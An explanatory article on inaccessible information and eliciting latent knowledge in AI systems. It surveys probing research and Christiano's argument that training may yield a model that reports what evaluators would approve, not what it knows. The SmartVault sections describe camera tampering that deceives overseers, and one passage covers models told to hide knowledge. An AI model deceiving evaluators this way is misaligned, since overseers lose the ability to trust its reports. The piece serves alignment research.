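# Accessible and Inaccessible Knowledge in AI Systems, and the Cost of Aligned Proxies

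## What does it mean for an AI system to hold information that people cannot reliably get out of it?

In AI safety research, inaccessible information is information that people cannot check for themselves and that no available training method will get an AI system to report reliably, even when the system uses it. Paul Christiano's *Inaccessible Information* (2020) introduced the term with the example of a model that predicts what a woman called Alice will say next. The model's owner can test its predictions by waiting for Alice to speak. A model that predicts her words very well probably represents her thoughts somewhere in its computations, because they largely explain what she says. But the model outputs only words, and nobody has given it a way to report her thoughts. Its owner can learn them only indirectly, for instance by having the model predict what she would say in various circumstances.

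Christiano was concerned with alignment, the problem of building AI systems that pursue what people actually care about. If much of the world's important information is inaccessible, aligned systems may have to do without it while unaligned ones exploit it. Whether that follows depends a good deal on what "inaccessible" means.

### Terms from machine learning

A model is a program that turns an input into an output using a very large number of adjustable numbers, called parameters. A training procedure sets these parameters. It runs the model on many examples, scores each output with a loss (a number that gets lower as the output gets better), and adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the loss. *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* describes a world that has invented machine learning but not Newtonian mechanics. People there record the positions of the planets over a few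 hundred days, train a model on the record, and get accurate predictions many days ahead. The loss is the gap between predicted and observed positions, and it contains no law of gravitation. People end up with good forecasts and a long list of numbers.

Developers often have no record of correct outputs, so they train on feedback instead. A person, or some mechanism that stands in for a person, scores what the system does, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The rule the system learns for turning inputs into outputs is called its policy. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) illustrates a limit of this feedback with a weather reporter. The system receives a question and a report with three measurements (temperature, rainfall and wind speed). It earns a reward of 1 if the question is about one of the measurements and its answer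 matches the value in the report, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the question is whether the sun was shining. A good system can infer this, because sunshine affects temperature and rainfall, but the developers have no measurement of sunshine and so cannot make the reward depend on it.

But they can reward answers that agree with their guess from the thermometer. That guess is then a proxy for the sunshine. A proxy is an accessible quantity that developers train a system to pursue in place of what they care about.

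The other key term throughout is competitiveness. An aligned system is competitive if it performs about as well as the best unaligned one, at about the same expense. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) require that training a system with a method for getting honest answers use only slightly more computation than training the same system without it. They set this requirement because they expect strong incentives to build whatever works best, so a safe method that needs much more computation might not be adopted.

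### Christiano's definition

Information can become accessible in two ways. The simpler way is for people to check it directly, perhaps with the help of other accessible information. For example, people can check a claim about what Alice will do. They can also check, at least probabilistically, a claim about what she would do under conditions an experimenter can create, by running randomised experiments. They cannot directly check claims about her thoughts or about what she would do under conditions nobody can create. Some tests are easy and others take years, but Christiano sets these differences aside and counts a claim as checkable if people could test it even once during training.

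The other way information can be accessible is through transfer. The simplest model that answers accessible questions correctly may also correctly answer questions it wasn't trained on, and Christiano counts those answers as accessible too. The Alignment Newsletter, a weekly digest of research, gave the example of a system trained to predict what happens a day ahead that turns out to predict what happens a month ahead. This could well happen if the simplest way to predict tomorrow were an accurate simulation of physics, because the same simulation could run for longer. Christiano calls this kind of transfer dicey and says he does not know whether long-range predictions are accessible.

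Information is accessible if it belongs to the smallest set that is closed under checking and transfer, and inaccessible otherwise. "Closed" means that applying either mechanism to things in the set never leads outside it, and "smallest" means that nothing gets in any other way. The set grows in rounds, starting with what people can check unaided, such as the reading on a thermometer. If a model that predicts such readings also correctly reports how cold it got in a valley with no thermometer, that temperature enters the set by transfer. People can then use the temperature to check a claim about whether a water pipe in the valley froze, which adds that information too. The set is complete when a round adds nothing new.

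Christiano explains why Alice's thoughts may not become accessible by transfer, even if the model already represents them. Predicting accessible facts may take almost all the work that reporting inaccessible ones would take, but still leave out a "last mile", the extra machinery that turns an internal representation into a statement people can understand. Christiano and colleagues describe what this machinery could look like in an easy case. Suppose a model tracks a diamond by storing what is at every position (x, y, z) in space. The diamond's owners think in coarser terms, such as whether it is in the vault, in a robber's pack, or out of the country. The last mile is a function that searches the positions for the diamond and looks up which of the owners' categories its position falls under.

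That function is short because the example is simple. In a real network, nobody knows in advance where the diamond's coordinates are, or whether the network stores anything like coordinates. The three authors concede that they cannot say precisely what such a function should do in general, or even why one should exist. A model predicts equally well with or without the function, so training on predictions alone does nothing to produce it.

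### Four of Christiano's pairs

Christiano lists ten pairs of questions. In each pair, the first is a candidate for accessible information and the second for inaccessible information. The pairs differ from each other more than they appear to in the list, and the differences affect what one could do about each.

Anyone can answer "What's on my financial statement?" by reading the statement. But its owner cares about "How much money do I really have?", which depends on who effectively controls the account and what would happen if he tried to spend the money. He can test this by spending a little, but that only checks a small sum on one day. Christiano adds that if the owner mostly cares about inaccessible facts, then the outcome of spending the money may itself be inaccessible.

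Answering "What do I see on my computer screen?" may not reliably answer "Is my computer compromised?", because an intruder may control what the screen shows. A virus scanner displays its result on the same screen. The owner can take the machine to a specialist, but the answer then depends on whether the specialist's instruments are sound. The state of the computer is therefore accessible when the intruder is clumsy, but much less accessible when the intruder controls everything the owner is likely to look at.

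A third pair of questions is "Is this argument convincing?" and "Is this argument correct?" Showing an argument to people reveals whether it convinces them. Correctness is sometimes accessible too, as when a program checks a formal proof line by line. But most arguments about medicine or policy have no such check, and someone convinced by a bad argument feels the same conviction as someone convinced by a good one.

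The pair "What will happen tomorrow?" and "What will happen in a year?" is unlike the other three, because in a year anybody can look. The answer is out of reach only while training lasts. Developers can also get some evidence on the transfer beforehand, by training a model on data up to a past date and scoring its forecasts for the year after. There is no comparable exercise for Alice's thoughts, since no archive of her past thoughts exists to score the model against. (Her own reports are an archive of what she said.)

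### Can anyone trust information obtained by transfer?

In the discussion under his essay Christiano offered another version of the definition, which he described as more formal but less correct. It treats a piece of information as a function *f* that takes a possible world and returns an answer. The function for "What is the weight of Neptune?" returns Neptune's weight in whichever world one supplies. A new function *f\** is accessible if people can check a claimed value of it, using other accessible functions as oracles (that is, looking up their values freely). It is also accessible if one can find an encoding *R*, which turns functions into inputs, and a particular input *r\**, such that the following holds:

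- let *g* be the simplest rule for which *g*(*R*(*f*)) = *f*(real world), for every accessible *f*;
- then *g*(*r\**) = *f\**(real world).

In words, a new question is accessible if the simplest rule that gets every accessible question right also gets the new one right, once someone finds the correct way to put it to the rule. Read literally, this counts too many questions as accessible, because if the true answer to *f\** is "yes", the code of any accessible question whose answer is "yes" will do as *r\**. The definition would also need to require that *r\** really be a way of asking *f\**, which is about as hard to make precise as the informal definition.

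The formal version came up because a commenter asked why the simplest model's outputs should count as accessible, since that model might say whatever its trainers want to hear. Christiano replied that only correct transfer counts. If a model transfers to saying that Neptune weighs 100 kg, Neptune's weight has not become accessible. The commenter's next objection is harder to answer. People who cannot tell correct transfer from incorrect transfer have no reason to trust either, so correct transfer barely helps them.

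This seems right, but the definition is still coherent. Accessibility, as Christiano defines it, is then a fact about a model and the world that people may be unable to recognise. *Introduction to inaccessible information*, a later explanatory post, sets a stricter condition. People must be able either to check a claim directly or to build a trusted model that checks it for them. For example, they might extend the predictions of a trusted short-term weather forecaster to test a long-term hurricane forecaster. Someone still has to judge that the short-term forecaster can be trusted beyond the range in which it has proved reliable. In practice, people can rely on only some of the information that the definition counts as accessible, and how much will vary by subject.

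### Not knowing, not reporting, and having nothing to report

The definition of inaccessible information includes many things that no AI system knows either, probably including the number of fish in some unvisited lake a thousand years ago. Grouping these with Alice's thoughts would make the problem look larger than it is, so it helps to consider the possibilities separately.

A system may lack the information. Friedl and colleagues describe a system as being in a position to guess a variable correctly if each set of observations it could receive makes one value the most likely, and that value is almost always the true one. If the measurements in the weather report contain no information about the sunshine, the weather reporter is not in that position, and no way of questioning it will help.

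The system may also hold the information and give it when asked, as the weather reporter does with temperature. Developers can compare its answers with the report, reward the correct ones, and have reasonable grounds for trusting its answers about similar reports.

An AI system may also know something and still give no answer that people can rely on, which is the case that concerned Christiano. A system's latent knowledge is the information that its internal computation represents and uses, whether or not its outputs state it. Elicitation is any method of getting the system to report this knowledge, and the general problem is called eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. On matters people cannot check, the obvious method of asking questions and rewarding good answers may produce a system that gives whatever answer its evaluator would judge correct.

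Such a gap between system and questioner can arise when one party has an observation that the other lacks. Friedl and colleagues give the example of Neptune. Astronomers inferred its existence from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, but none of them had observed it until Johann Galle pointed a telescope at it in September 1846. A gap can also arise when both parties have the same data but one infers more from it. For example, a drone may stream its laser range measurements to its operator, who sees only a cloud of points, while the drone's software works out the size and distance of the objects ahead.

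Finally, there may be no fact to know. Christiano and colleagues discuss an AI system that builds a strawberry atom by atom. Nothing settles which arrangements of atoms count as a strawberry, so no answer to whether this is really one is clearly wrong, and they would not hold any answer against the system. They suggest asking instead why the thing on the plate looks like a strawberry. If a machine assembled it by a process nobody understands, then "because it grew on a strawberry plant" is unambiguously false. They say much the same about a chair that someone has secretly swapped for a look-alike. People can argue about whether a chair is still the same one after gradual repairs, but it is plainly wrong to say that this one looks the same because nothing happened to it.

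"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also includes a less clear-cut example. Suppose people believe that miasma, a kind of bad air, causes flu, and the system has a model of viruses. Ten guests at a party fall ill, and someone asks whether there was miasma. The paper's preferred answer is "yes", because something real produced the pattern that people use the word for. If someone had poisoned the guests, the preferred answer would be "no". The paper describes these boundaries as fuzzy and generally focuses on narrow elicitation, which means getting honest answers only to questions that people already understand and that have an unambiguous answer.

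This leaves out facts for which people have no concept. *Introduction to inaccessible information* gives the example of Alice coughing because of exotic nanobots that are not part of anyone's picture of the world. A system that maps its findings onto human categories might report only that Alice is sick. One reader of that post remarked that such examples always cheat a little, because they have to name something that supposedly has no name. The remark is fair, and it also suggests that people would find it difficult to notice how much information of this kind they were missing.

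### When does a system "know" something?

A system that does not know something and a system that knows it but does not report it may look the same to a questioner, because both give a wrong answer. Telling them apart requires a standard for when a system knows something. Christiano and colleagues offer informal criteria, which their main example illustrates. In it, an AI system called the SmartVault guards a diamond. A model predicts what the vault's camera will show after any given sequence of actions, and the system carries out actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond on its pedestal while a robber carries the diamond away. The model might predict this reassuring video correctly and still answer "yes" when someone asks whether the camera shows what is really happening in the room.

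The three authors would take it as strong evidence that the system knew the better answer, "no", if all of the following hold.

- The question is about something in the world, and its meaning is clear both here and in the relevant training examples.
- The two answers are very different. (With a numerical question, the gap has to be large compared with the uncertainty about the number.)
- The fact has observable effects that people roughly understand. People know what a working camera shows during a robbery.
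- The system has a command of the relevant language. It can predict what people would say about cameras and tampering in hypothetical cases, and it would answer correctly in cases that people could judge for themselves, provided that doing so lowered its loss.
- The fact matters for the loss, in that the best prediction would have been different if the camera had been working.
- Some feature of the system's computation is robustly correlated with the fact, and this correlation is part of what makes the loss low.
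- On this particular input, the system's output scores much better in the actual world than it would have if "yes" had been the right answer, and the same feature accounts for the difference. Here, a working camera would have shown the robber, and the prediction of an undisturbed diamond would have failed.

The authors do not present these conditions as a definition. They say that knowledge may exist where some of the conditions fail, and they can imagine a system that meets all of them and still, intuitively, does not know. They cannot test the conditions on an arbitrary system, and they consider human judgement the final arbiter until someone solves the problem. This is enough for their purposes, because they invent hypothetical systems to find out whether a proposed training method could go wrong, and they can stipulate what happens inside those systems.

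The standard is much harder to meet with an actual network. The first five conditions concern the question, the world and the system's behaviour, so an experimenter can partly establish them without looking inside the network. For the last two, the experimenter has to find the relevant feature in the computation and show that the network uses it. If a system predicts well but answers badly, that is good evidence of latent knowledge, but it doesn't establish all seven conditions.

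### Truthful answers and honest answers

What should one want from a system that does know things? The natural reply is true answers. Friedl and colleagues argue that this is the wrong target. They distinguish two models of the same situation: the true causal structure of the environment, and the system's own representation of it, which stands for what the system believes. Let *Y* be the variable that a question is about. An answer *y* is truthful if *Y* = *y* in fact. It is honest if *y* is the value that the system's own representation makes most probable, given what the system observes:

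P(*Y* = *y* | observations) ≥ P(*Y* = *y′* | observations), for every other possible value *y′*,

where P is the probability according to the system and not the true one.

A football referee's honest call can be wrong for at least two reasons. One referee relies on linesmen who are right 99 per cent of the time, but this time they mistakenly report offside, and he calls it. He did as well as anyone in his place could have. Another referee has linesmen who never err, but he is convinced that someone has bribed them. When they correctly report that a goal was good, he discounts the report and disallows the goal. His call is also honest, given what he believes, though he had all the information he needed to get it right.

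A system with limited information cannot always be truthful, but it can always be honest. Friedl and colleagues prove that if a system is capable enough and is in a position to guess a variable correctly, its honest policies about that variable are exactly its truthful ones. The result holds for almost all environments in which the system makes a single decision that affects only its own reward. This is encouraging because rewarding true answers would then also reward honest ones, but it does not help with questions whose answers developers cannot grade.

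The definition of honesty also depends on how a question is interpreted. "What was the weather like?" could be a request for the system's belief, if it has a definite one, for a probability for each kind of weather, or, for a quantity such as rainfall, for the expected amount. Friedl and colleagues interpret it as a request for the system's best guess. Under that interpretation, a system that gives sunshine a probability of 0.6, and rain and fog 0.2 each, answers honestly if it says the sun was shining. A listener might well become more confident than those probabilities warrant, so another interpretation would serve people better in some settings.

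Describing an AI system as having beliefs is contentious. Some philosophers hold that believing something means having an internal representation of the right sort, others that it means being disposed to behave in certain ways. Friedl and colleagues try to stay neutral by treating a belief as part of the system's causal model of the world. The dispute matters somewhat in practice when a system predicts one thing and says another, because anyone who takes a purely behavioural view has to decide whether the prediction or the statement reveals the belief. Christiano and colleagues avoid a straight choice between the two views, since their criteria cover behaviour and also require a feature of the computation that explains it.

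Friedl and colleagues acknowledge a more serious gap in their definition, which assumes that the system and the people questioning it divide the world into the same variables. If a question concerns something the system does not represent, the formula has no probabilities to compare, and it is unclear what an honest answer would be.

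## Is there evidence that present systems know more than they report?

Researchers have looked for latent knowledge mainly in large language models, networks trained to continue text. A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. A series of stages called layers revises these vectors, and the model uses the output of the last layer to compute a probability for every possible next token. It writes by choosing a likely token, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Users see only the tokens, but anyone who has the model's files can also record the intermediate vectors, called hidden states, which should contain evidence of any knowledge the model doesn't report.

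### Facts a model recognises but does not state

A single reply is a poor measure of what a model knows, because a different wording of the question may produce a different reply. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, therefore measured how well a model can tell right answers from wrong ones. They collected many candidate answers to each question, scored every candidate, and calculated

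K = (right–wrong pairs in which the right answer scores higher) ÷ (all right–wrong pairs).

A perfect ranking gives a K of 1, and random scores give about 0.5. External scores use only the probabilities the model assigns to tokens, while internal scores can also use its hidden states. On this definition, a model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal score gives a higher average K than every external score, by more than chance would explain.

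Gekhman and colleagues tested three of the many possible external scores. The first was the probability that the model would write the answer, and the second was the same probability adjusted for the answer's length. For the third, they showed the model the question with a candidate answer, asked whether the answer was correct, and took the probability of the word "True". Their internal score came from a probe, a small separate classifier that receives a hidden state and estimates whether the answer is correct. The probe was linear, so it only computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state.

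The researchers tested three open models of seven to nine billion parameters (Llama, Mistral and Gemma) on about 1,700 questions about whom someone had married, who made a product, which label an artist recorded for, or who wrote a book. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from the model and had another language model grade them. If the samples didn't include the dataset's correct answer, they added it.

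The probe gave a higher K than any external score for every model and every kind of fact. The relative gap averaged 40 per cent, so if the best external score ranked 50 per cent of pairs correctly, a gap of that size would mean the probe ranked 70 per cent correctly. The gap ranged from 14 per cent for Llama to 57 per cent for Gemma. The "True" score was always the best external score, and it is why Llama's gap is small. This suggests that a model will recognise some answers it fails to write if someone offers them, and detecting this doesn't require access to its hidden states.

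One of the questions was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.012, and it never wrote "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts. The probe ranked both "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo" above all four wrong candidates.

Such cases made up 7.2 per cent of questions. In each, the model wrote no correct answer in 1,000 attempts and gave the dataset's answer a probability below 1 per cent, yet the probe ranked every right answer above every wrong one. This limits the gain from sampling many answers and letting the probe choose one. That method had an average accuracy of 23.7 per cent, compared with 21.2 per cent when the model wrote a single answer by taking the most likely token at each step. Accuracy would have reached 32 per cent if the correct answer had always been among the candidates,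 but ensuring that requires already knowing the correct answer.

"Knows perfectly" is a strong description of these cases, though. For the Volvo question, the probe gave "Volvo" a score of 0.080 and "BMW Group" 0.065, and a random ordering of the six candidates would put both correct ones on top one time in 15. Luck probably explains some of the 7.2 per cent, and how much depends on how many distinct wrong candidates each question had. Luck is a less plausible explanation for the average gap, which was statistically significant in all twelve comparisons.

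### A gap can have a dull explanation

Azaria and Mitchell found that a model's hidden states track whether a statement is true even when the model confidently asserts a falsehood. *Structured but Silent* (2026), which cites their work, extends the comparison from facts to the model's assessment of a task. It trains probes on hidden states at the end of a user's request to predict which outside capabilities the request calls for, and compares these predictions with the model's own stated classifications in four model families.

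A probe can be more accurate than a model's stated answers even when nothing is hidden. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes a small model that answers "yes" on every trial of a balanced yes/no test and so scores exactly 50 per cent. A probe does much better, but so does looking at the probabilities the model assigned to "yes" and "no". The size of the margin between them indicates the correct answer, although "yes" is always more probable, so the model always says "yes". Moving the threshold for answering "yes" recovers the correct answers from the outputs alone.

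This objection matters most for studies that compare a probe with a model's outputs. It applies less to Gekhman and colleagues, because K depends only on the order of the candidates for one question. A constant lean towards "True" would raise every candidate's score without changing the order. Gekhman and colleagues' conclusion still depends on the three external scores they tried, and a better way of using the outputs might narrow the gap.

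### Chess ideas that people did not have

These studies tested language models on facts that people had already written down. In chess, though, a system may have worked out something new. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned the game without human knowledge of how to play it well and became far stronger than any person. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to find ideas in AlphaZero's network that human players lacked, and then to teach players those ideas.

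They assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the network's hidden states, and they used AlphaZero's own choices to find it. Before moving, AlphaZero searches through possible continuations and prefers one of them. Let *z*⁺ₜ be the hidden state at step *t* of the preferred continuation and *z*⁻ₜ the hidden state at the same step of a continuation it rated lower. The researchers looked for a vector *v* such that

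*v* · *z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ₜ at every step *t*,

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. In words, the concept has to be at least as present along the preferred line as along the rejected one. (They reversed the inequality for things AlphaZero was steering away from.) Many vectors satisfy these conditions, so they took the one whose entries have the smallest total size, which tends to leave most entries at zero. They also compared the preferred line with several rejected ones that branched off at different moves, to reduce the chance of picking up noise.

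A vector found this way might be meaningless or already familiar to chess players. To screen for novelty, the researchers ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network. In two late layers, AlphaZero's positions varied along more independent directions than the human ones, and the researchers kept concepts that drew on this extra variation. To screen for teachability, they showed another AI agent example positions for a concept it had not learned and checked whether it then improved faster on positions of that kind. Examples chosen with a random vector should produce no such improvement.

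Four leading grandmasters then tried a set of positions, studied AlphaZero's moves, and tried further positions built on the same concepts. In one position, most players would capture a pawn or piece with the rook and press the attack on Black's weakened king. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen to regroup on the other side of the board, which gives Black time to respond but is the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

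The grandmasters found AlphaZero's moves more often after the teaching than before it, and their comments indicated that they understood the plans. This is encouraging, but the study only compared four people with their own earlier performance, so they may have improved by getting used to the kind of position rather than by learning the concept. The scoring also counted AlphaZero's move as the correct one, which is reasonable because the program is so much stronger than the grandmasters, but it means that the test measured agreement with AlphaZero.

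### What a model can put into words

A model may fail to state something because nothing prompted it to, or because it holds the information in a form it cannot report. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tried to distinguish these possibilities in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). The title refers to a theory that a small part of what the brain processes enters a shared "workspace", whose contents people can talk about and reason with, while everything else runs automatically.

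Their tool is called the Jacobian lens. It measures how a tiny change in a hidden state at one layer would alter the final layer, both at that point in the text and at later ones. For layer ℓ this is

*J*_ℓ = average of ∂*h*_final,t′ / ∂*h*_ℓ,t over positions *t* and *t′* ≥ *t*,

where *h* is the hidden state, and the average also runs over 1,000 passages of text. Combining this matrix with the model's last step, which turns hidden states into token scores, gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Moving a hidden state along the direction for "lightning" makes the model more disposed, on average across contexts, to say "lightning" at some point. Averaging is important because it picks out what the model could say in many settings, as opposed to what one passage happens to make it say.

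Only a few of these directions are strongly active at any moment. A small number of them can reproduce part of a hidden state, and the researchers call that part the J-space component. This component typically accounts for a small fraction of the variation in hidden states, and never for more than 10 per cent.

In the main experiment, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. When the model was about to say "soccer", they could make it report that it had been thinking of rugby by swapping the soccer direction for the rugby direction. They then repeated the experiment with fuller representations of each concept, taken from the model's hidden state just before it answered a request to talk about that concept. They split each representation into its J-space component, which held 6 to 7 per cent of the variance, and the remainder.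 Swapping the J-space component brought the new item into the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for a swap of the remainder scaled to the same size. When they also stopped the new concept from re-entering J-space at later layers, the effect of swapping the remainder fell to zero.

The first result is partly built into the method, since the lens selects directions for their effect on the model's words. The failure of the other 93 per cent is more informative, because it shows that a representation can contain a great deal that has almost no influence on what the model reports. This does not mean that the model cannot report 93 per cent of what it knows about rugby, because variance does not measure knowledge, and the remainder may consist largely of grammatical and other bookkeeping.

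Another experiment shows a model using information without preparing to state it. The model read a passage that called for an adjective next. When asked which word came next, it answered "unacceptable", an adjective, but "adjective" was not among the lens's top readings. When asked what part of speech came next, it answered correctly, and "adjective" appeared in the top readings while the model was still reading the passage. The model evidently relied on the grammatical category in both cases, but the label took a form it could report only when the question explicitly asked for it.

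The lens can also show content that the model could report but does not write. When the researchers told the model to work out 3² − 2 while copying an unrelated sentence, the readings moved from "arithmetic" to "nine" and then to "seven", but the output contained only the sentence. They found broadly similar behaviour in other Claude models, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model. The basic lens finds only concepts that a single token can express. It is even less able to find a concept for which people have no word.

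### From "decodable" to "known"

These studies all decode information from hidden states. We can say that the system knows this information only if it comes from the system rather than the decoder, and the system makes some use of it.

A decoder with enough capacity and training data could work out the answer from the model's internal states even if the model does not know it. Gekhman and colleagues guarded against this by using a linear probe and keeping the facts in the test questions out of the probe's training data. A probe trained on other people's marriages cannot have learned the name of the husband in a test question, though it could still have learned to detect general plausibility. *LUMOS* (2026) argues that probing studies seldom check what the model saw in training. If the model's training data did not include the fact, a high score for the right answer may only reflect a good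 guess.

One way to test whether a model knows more than it reports is to compare questions it knows the answer to with questions it doesn't. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) adapted a forensic method that shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible decoys and looks for a stronger reaction to it. The study gave eight models questions with candidate answers and used a decoder to read from their hidden states which candidate each model recognised. The decoder was right 70 to 87 per cent of the time (after correcting for uneven categories), against 25 per cent by chance. On questions the models did not know, it was right 28 to 40 per cent of the time, which suggests that plausibility helps the decoder somewhat but cannot explain most of its success. Its accuracy stayed high when models were told or trained to hide what they knew. When unlearning had removed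 the knowledge, accuracy fell to the level of unknown questions, which should not have happened if the decoder was working out the answers for itself.

Whether the system uses the information is harder to establish. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four conditions that a representation should meet to count as a belief. A representation can meet them to different degrees, and the paper leaves open the possibility that language models have nothing that meets them.

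- **Accuracy.** What one decodes should be mostly true on subjects where the model ought to have true beliefs.
- **Coherence.** It should respect logic and survive rephrasing. A model that believes Paris is in France should disbelieve that Paris is not in France.
- **Uniformity.** The same way of decoding should work for different subjects.
- **Use.** The model should rely on the representation, in the way one relies on a belief, when it works out what to say.

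None of these criteria is enough alone. On any practical set of test sentences, truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online, so a probe may have found one of those instead. In earlier work, Levinstein and Herrmann tested probes that Azaria and Mitchell had trained on sentences without negations. Accuracy on common facts dropped from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent once the test included sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". Coherence is not enough either, because other sets of claims, such as what most Westerners believe, could also be coherent.

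The probe in *Inside-Out* does reasonably well on accuracy, at least compared with the model's outputs. The evidence on coherence is thinner. A perfect K requires every wording of the right answer to outrank every wrong answer, but *Inside-Out* used only one wording of each question. The probe was trained and tested on the same four kinds of fact, so its results reveal little about uniformity. *Inside-Out* also did not test use, since it did not alter the hidden states to see whether the model's answers changed. This matters for the answers that the model never wrote, because the most obvious sign that a model uses a fact would be that the fact appears in its text.

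The workspace study is strongest on causal evidence and generality, where *Inside-Out* is weakest. Changing the representation changes what the model reports, and one matrix for each layer, computed from general text, works for sports, arithmetic and much else. But the lens mostly reads words rather than claims. Finding "soccer" in a hidden state shows that the model is representing the concept, but not whether it believes anything about soccer. Accuracy and coherence apply more naturally to the arithmetic example, where "nine" and "seven" are both correct steps.

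The conditions do not fit AlphaZero well, because a chess plan is not true or false in the way a sentence is. It is still reasonable to ask whether AlphaZero uses the concepts found in its network. The 2023 version of the chess study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tested this by strengthening concepts inside the network, but only concepts that people had already labelled. The evidence for the new concepts is that their vectors separate the lines AlphaZero prefers from those it rejects, and that others learn from the examples. Both results would be expected if AlphaZero used the concepts, but neither shows that it does.

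### Most of the tested facts are ones people can check

There is good evidence that language models report less information than their hidden states contain. Christiano's concern was narrower, since he counts anything people can check as accessible, whether or not a given model states it. The marriages and record labels in *Inside-Out* count as accessible because they are all in a public database. Friedl and colleagues likewise argue that "latent" in "eliciting latent knowledge" means latent to whoever is asking, and the researchers testing these models already had the answers.

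Such facts can be hard to extract even though people can check them. If a model never writes the right answer in 1,000 attempts, developers who reward correct answers will have nothing to reward. They could train the model on the right answer directly, but that would teach it the fact even if it hadn't already known it. People could still recognise a correct answer if the model gave one, so the difficulty is in eliciting it.

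AlphaZero comes closer to Christiano's case, since its concepts were apparently new to the best human players. However, people can test a chess plan by playing it out, and the teachability screen discarded any concept that another network could not learn from examples. The experiment shows that people can learn some of a system's unfamiliar knowledge, but it cannot show how much of the rest people would be unable to learn.

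The restriction to checkable facts is hard to avoid, because showing that a model knows an answer usually requires having that answer. Researchers could train a probe on facts people can check and apply it to facts they can't. This relies on uniformity, and Herrmann and Levinstein found the existing evidence on uniformity somewhat unfavourable. They cite work by Marks and Tegmark in which the direction separating true statements from false ones differed between positive and negative sentences about cities. If the direction can shift with the word "not", it might also shift between what Alice says and what she thinks.

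## Why does training a system to answer questions not guarantee that it reports what it knows?

If developers could train a system to say what it knows, nobody would need to decode its hidden states. Developers can do this for questions people can check by rewarding correct answers. For other questions, they have to reward answers that look good, and Christiano argued that a system may earn the best possible score without reporting what it knows.

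### Three models of Alice

Christiano compares three models. The first, M, predicts what Alice will say and answers other questions that people can check. It probably represents her thoughts along the way, but it outputs nothing about them. Another, M\*, uses all of M's machinery and also puts her thoughts into words. M\* is an honest reporter, a system that answers with its own best estimate. It is more complex than M because it includes the "last mile" that turns an internal representation into a statement people can understand.

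If developers reward only checkable answers, nothing in training favours adding the last mile, and they will probably get M. They can easily rule M out, though, because it has nothing to say when someone asks whether Alice is happy. They can require the model to answer such questions, and to give answers that are plausible and consistent with one another. Let *L*(*x*, *y*) be a loss that scores an answer *y* to a question *x* by these standards, and by accuracy wherever people can check. The third model, which Christiano calls BAD, gives the answer with the lowest loss:

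BAD(*x*) = the *y* for which *L*(*x*, *y*) is smallest.

BAD is an evaluation simulator, a system that gives whatever answer its evaluator would judge correct. In effect, it replaces "Is Alice happy?" with "Which answer to this question would my trainers score highest?" People can check answers to the second question just by scoring them, so M can already answer it. BAD therefore needs little more than M and a rule for making the substitution, while M\* needs M and new machinery for explaining Alice's mind. If training tends to find the simplest model with a low loss, it may well find BAD.

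BAD also has to achieve a low loss, which depends on how much M understands. A weak model would be bad at guessing what its trainers find believable, so it might score better by describing what it has worked out about Alice. Christiano expects this advantage to disappear by the time models reach roughly human level. BAD is built to give the best-scoring answer to every question, and when the trainers can check the answer, the best-scoring one is the true one. When they can't, M\* still gives its own estimate, which may sometimes look slightly wrong to them, so M\* can at best tie with BAD. Christiano grants that long answers and consistency checks complicate this argument, but he thinks a model that predicts the checks well enough will pass them.

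The claim about simplicity is less secure than the claim about loss. The substitution is short in English, but a network can only carry it out if it has a good model of its trainers, and it will already have one only if predicting checkable facts required it. That is probably true of a model trained on human writing, but probably not of the planet-predicting model from the earlier example. Its owners might also reward it for writing a short, plausible account of why the planets move as they do. Alex Flint's *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* points out that they would then be selecting for plausibility, which can be very far from the truth. But a network that has seen only planetary positions would have to learn from scratch what its readers find plausible, so BAD would no longer be simple to learn.

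### The SmartVault's reporter

Christiano and colleagues examine the problem in more detail using the SmartVault, the security system that guards a diamond. A model called the predictor forecasts the camera's video. They attach a reporter, an extra set of output layers that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If the reporter were honest, people could reject any plan that merely makes the video look good, even if they didn't understand how the trick worked.

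The obvious first training method is to start with easy cases. A weak AI system operates the vault, using plans simple enough for people to follow, and any tampering with the camera is clumsy. People label what happened, and the reporter learns to match their labels. The hope is that the reporter will keep answering honestly when a stronger system makes plans that nobody can follow. The three authors find this plausible at first sight, because the predictor has already inferred what is happening, and translating its conclusions may be the most natural way for the reporter to answer.

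To see how the method might fail, they suppose that the predictor reasons with a Bayes net, a network of variables joined by arrows in which each variable's probabilities depend on the variables whose arrows lead into it. A variable might be as broad as whether the diamond is in the room or as narrow as the voltage on a wire. Given the opening of the video and a plan, the predictor works out probabilities for everything else, including the rest of the video. If it expects the video to show a diamond because a robber will tamper with the camera, its variables must include the tampering. The people who label the training cases also reason with a Bayes net, but theirs has different variables.

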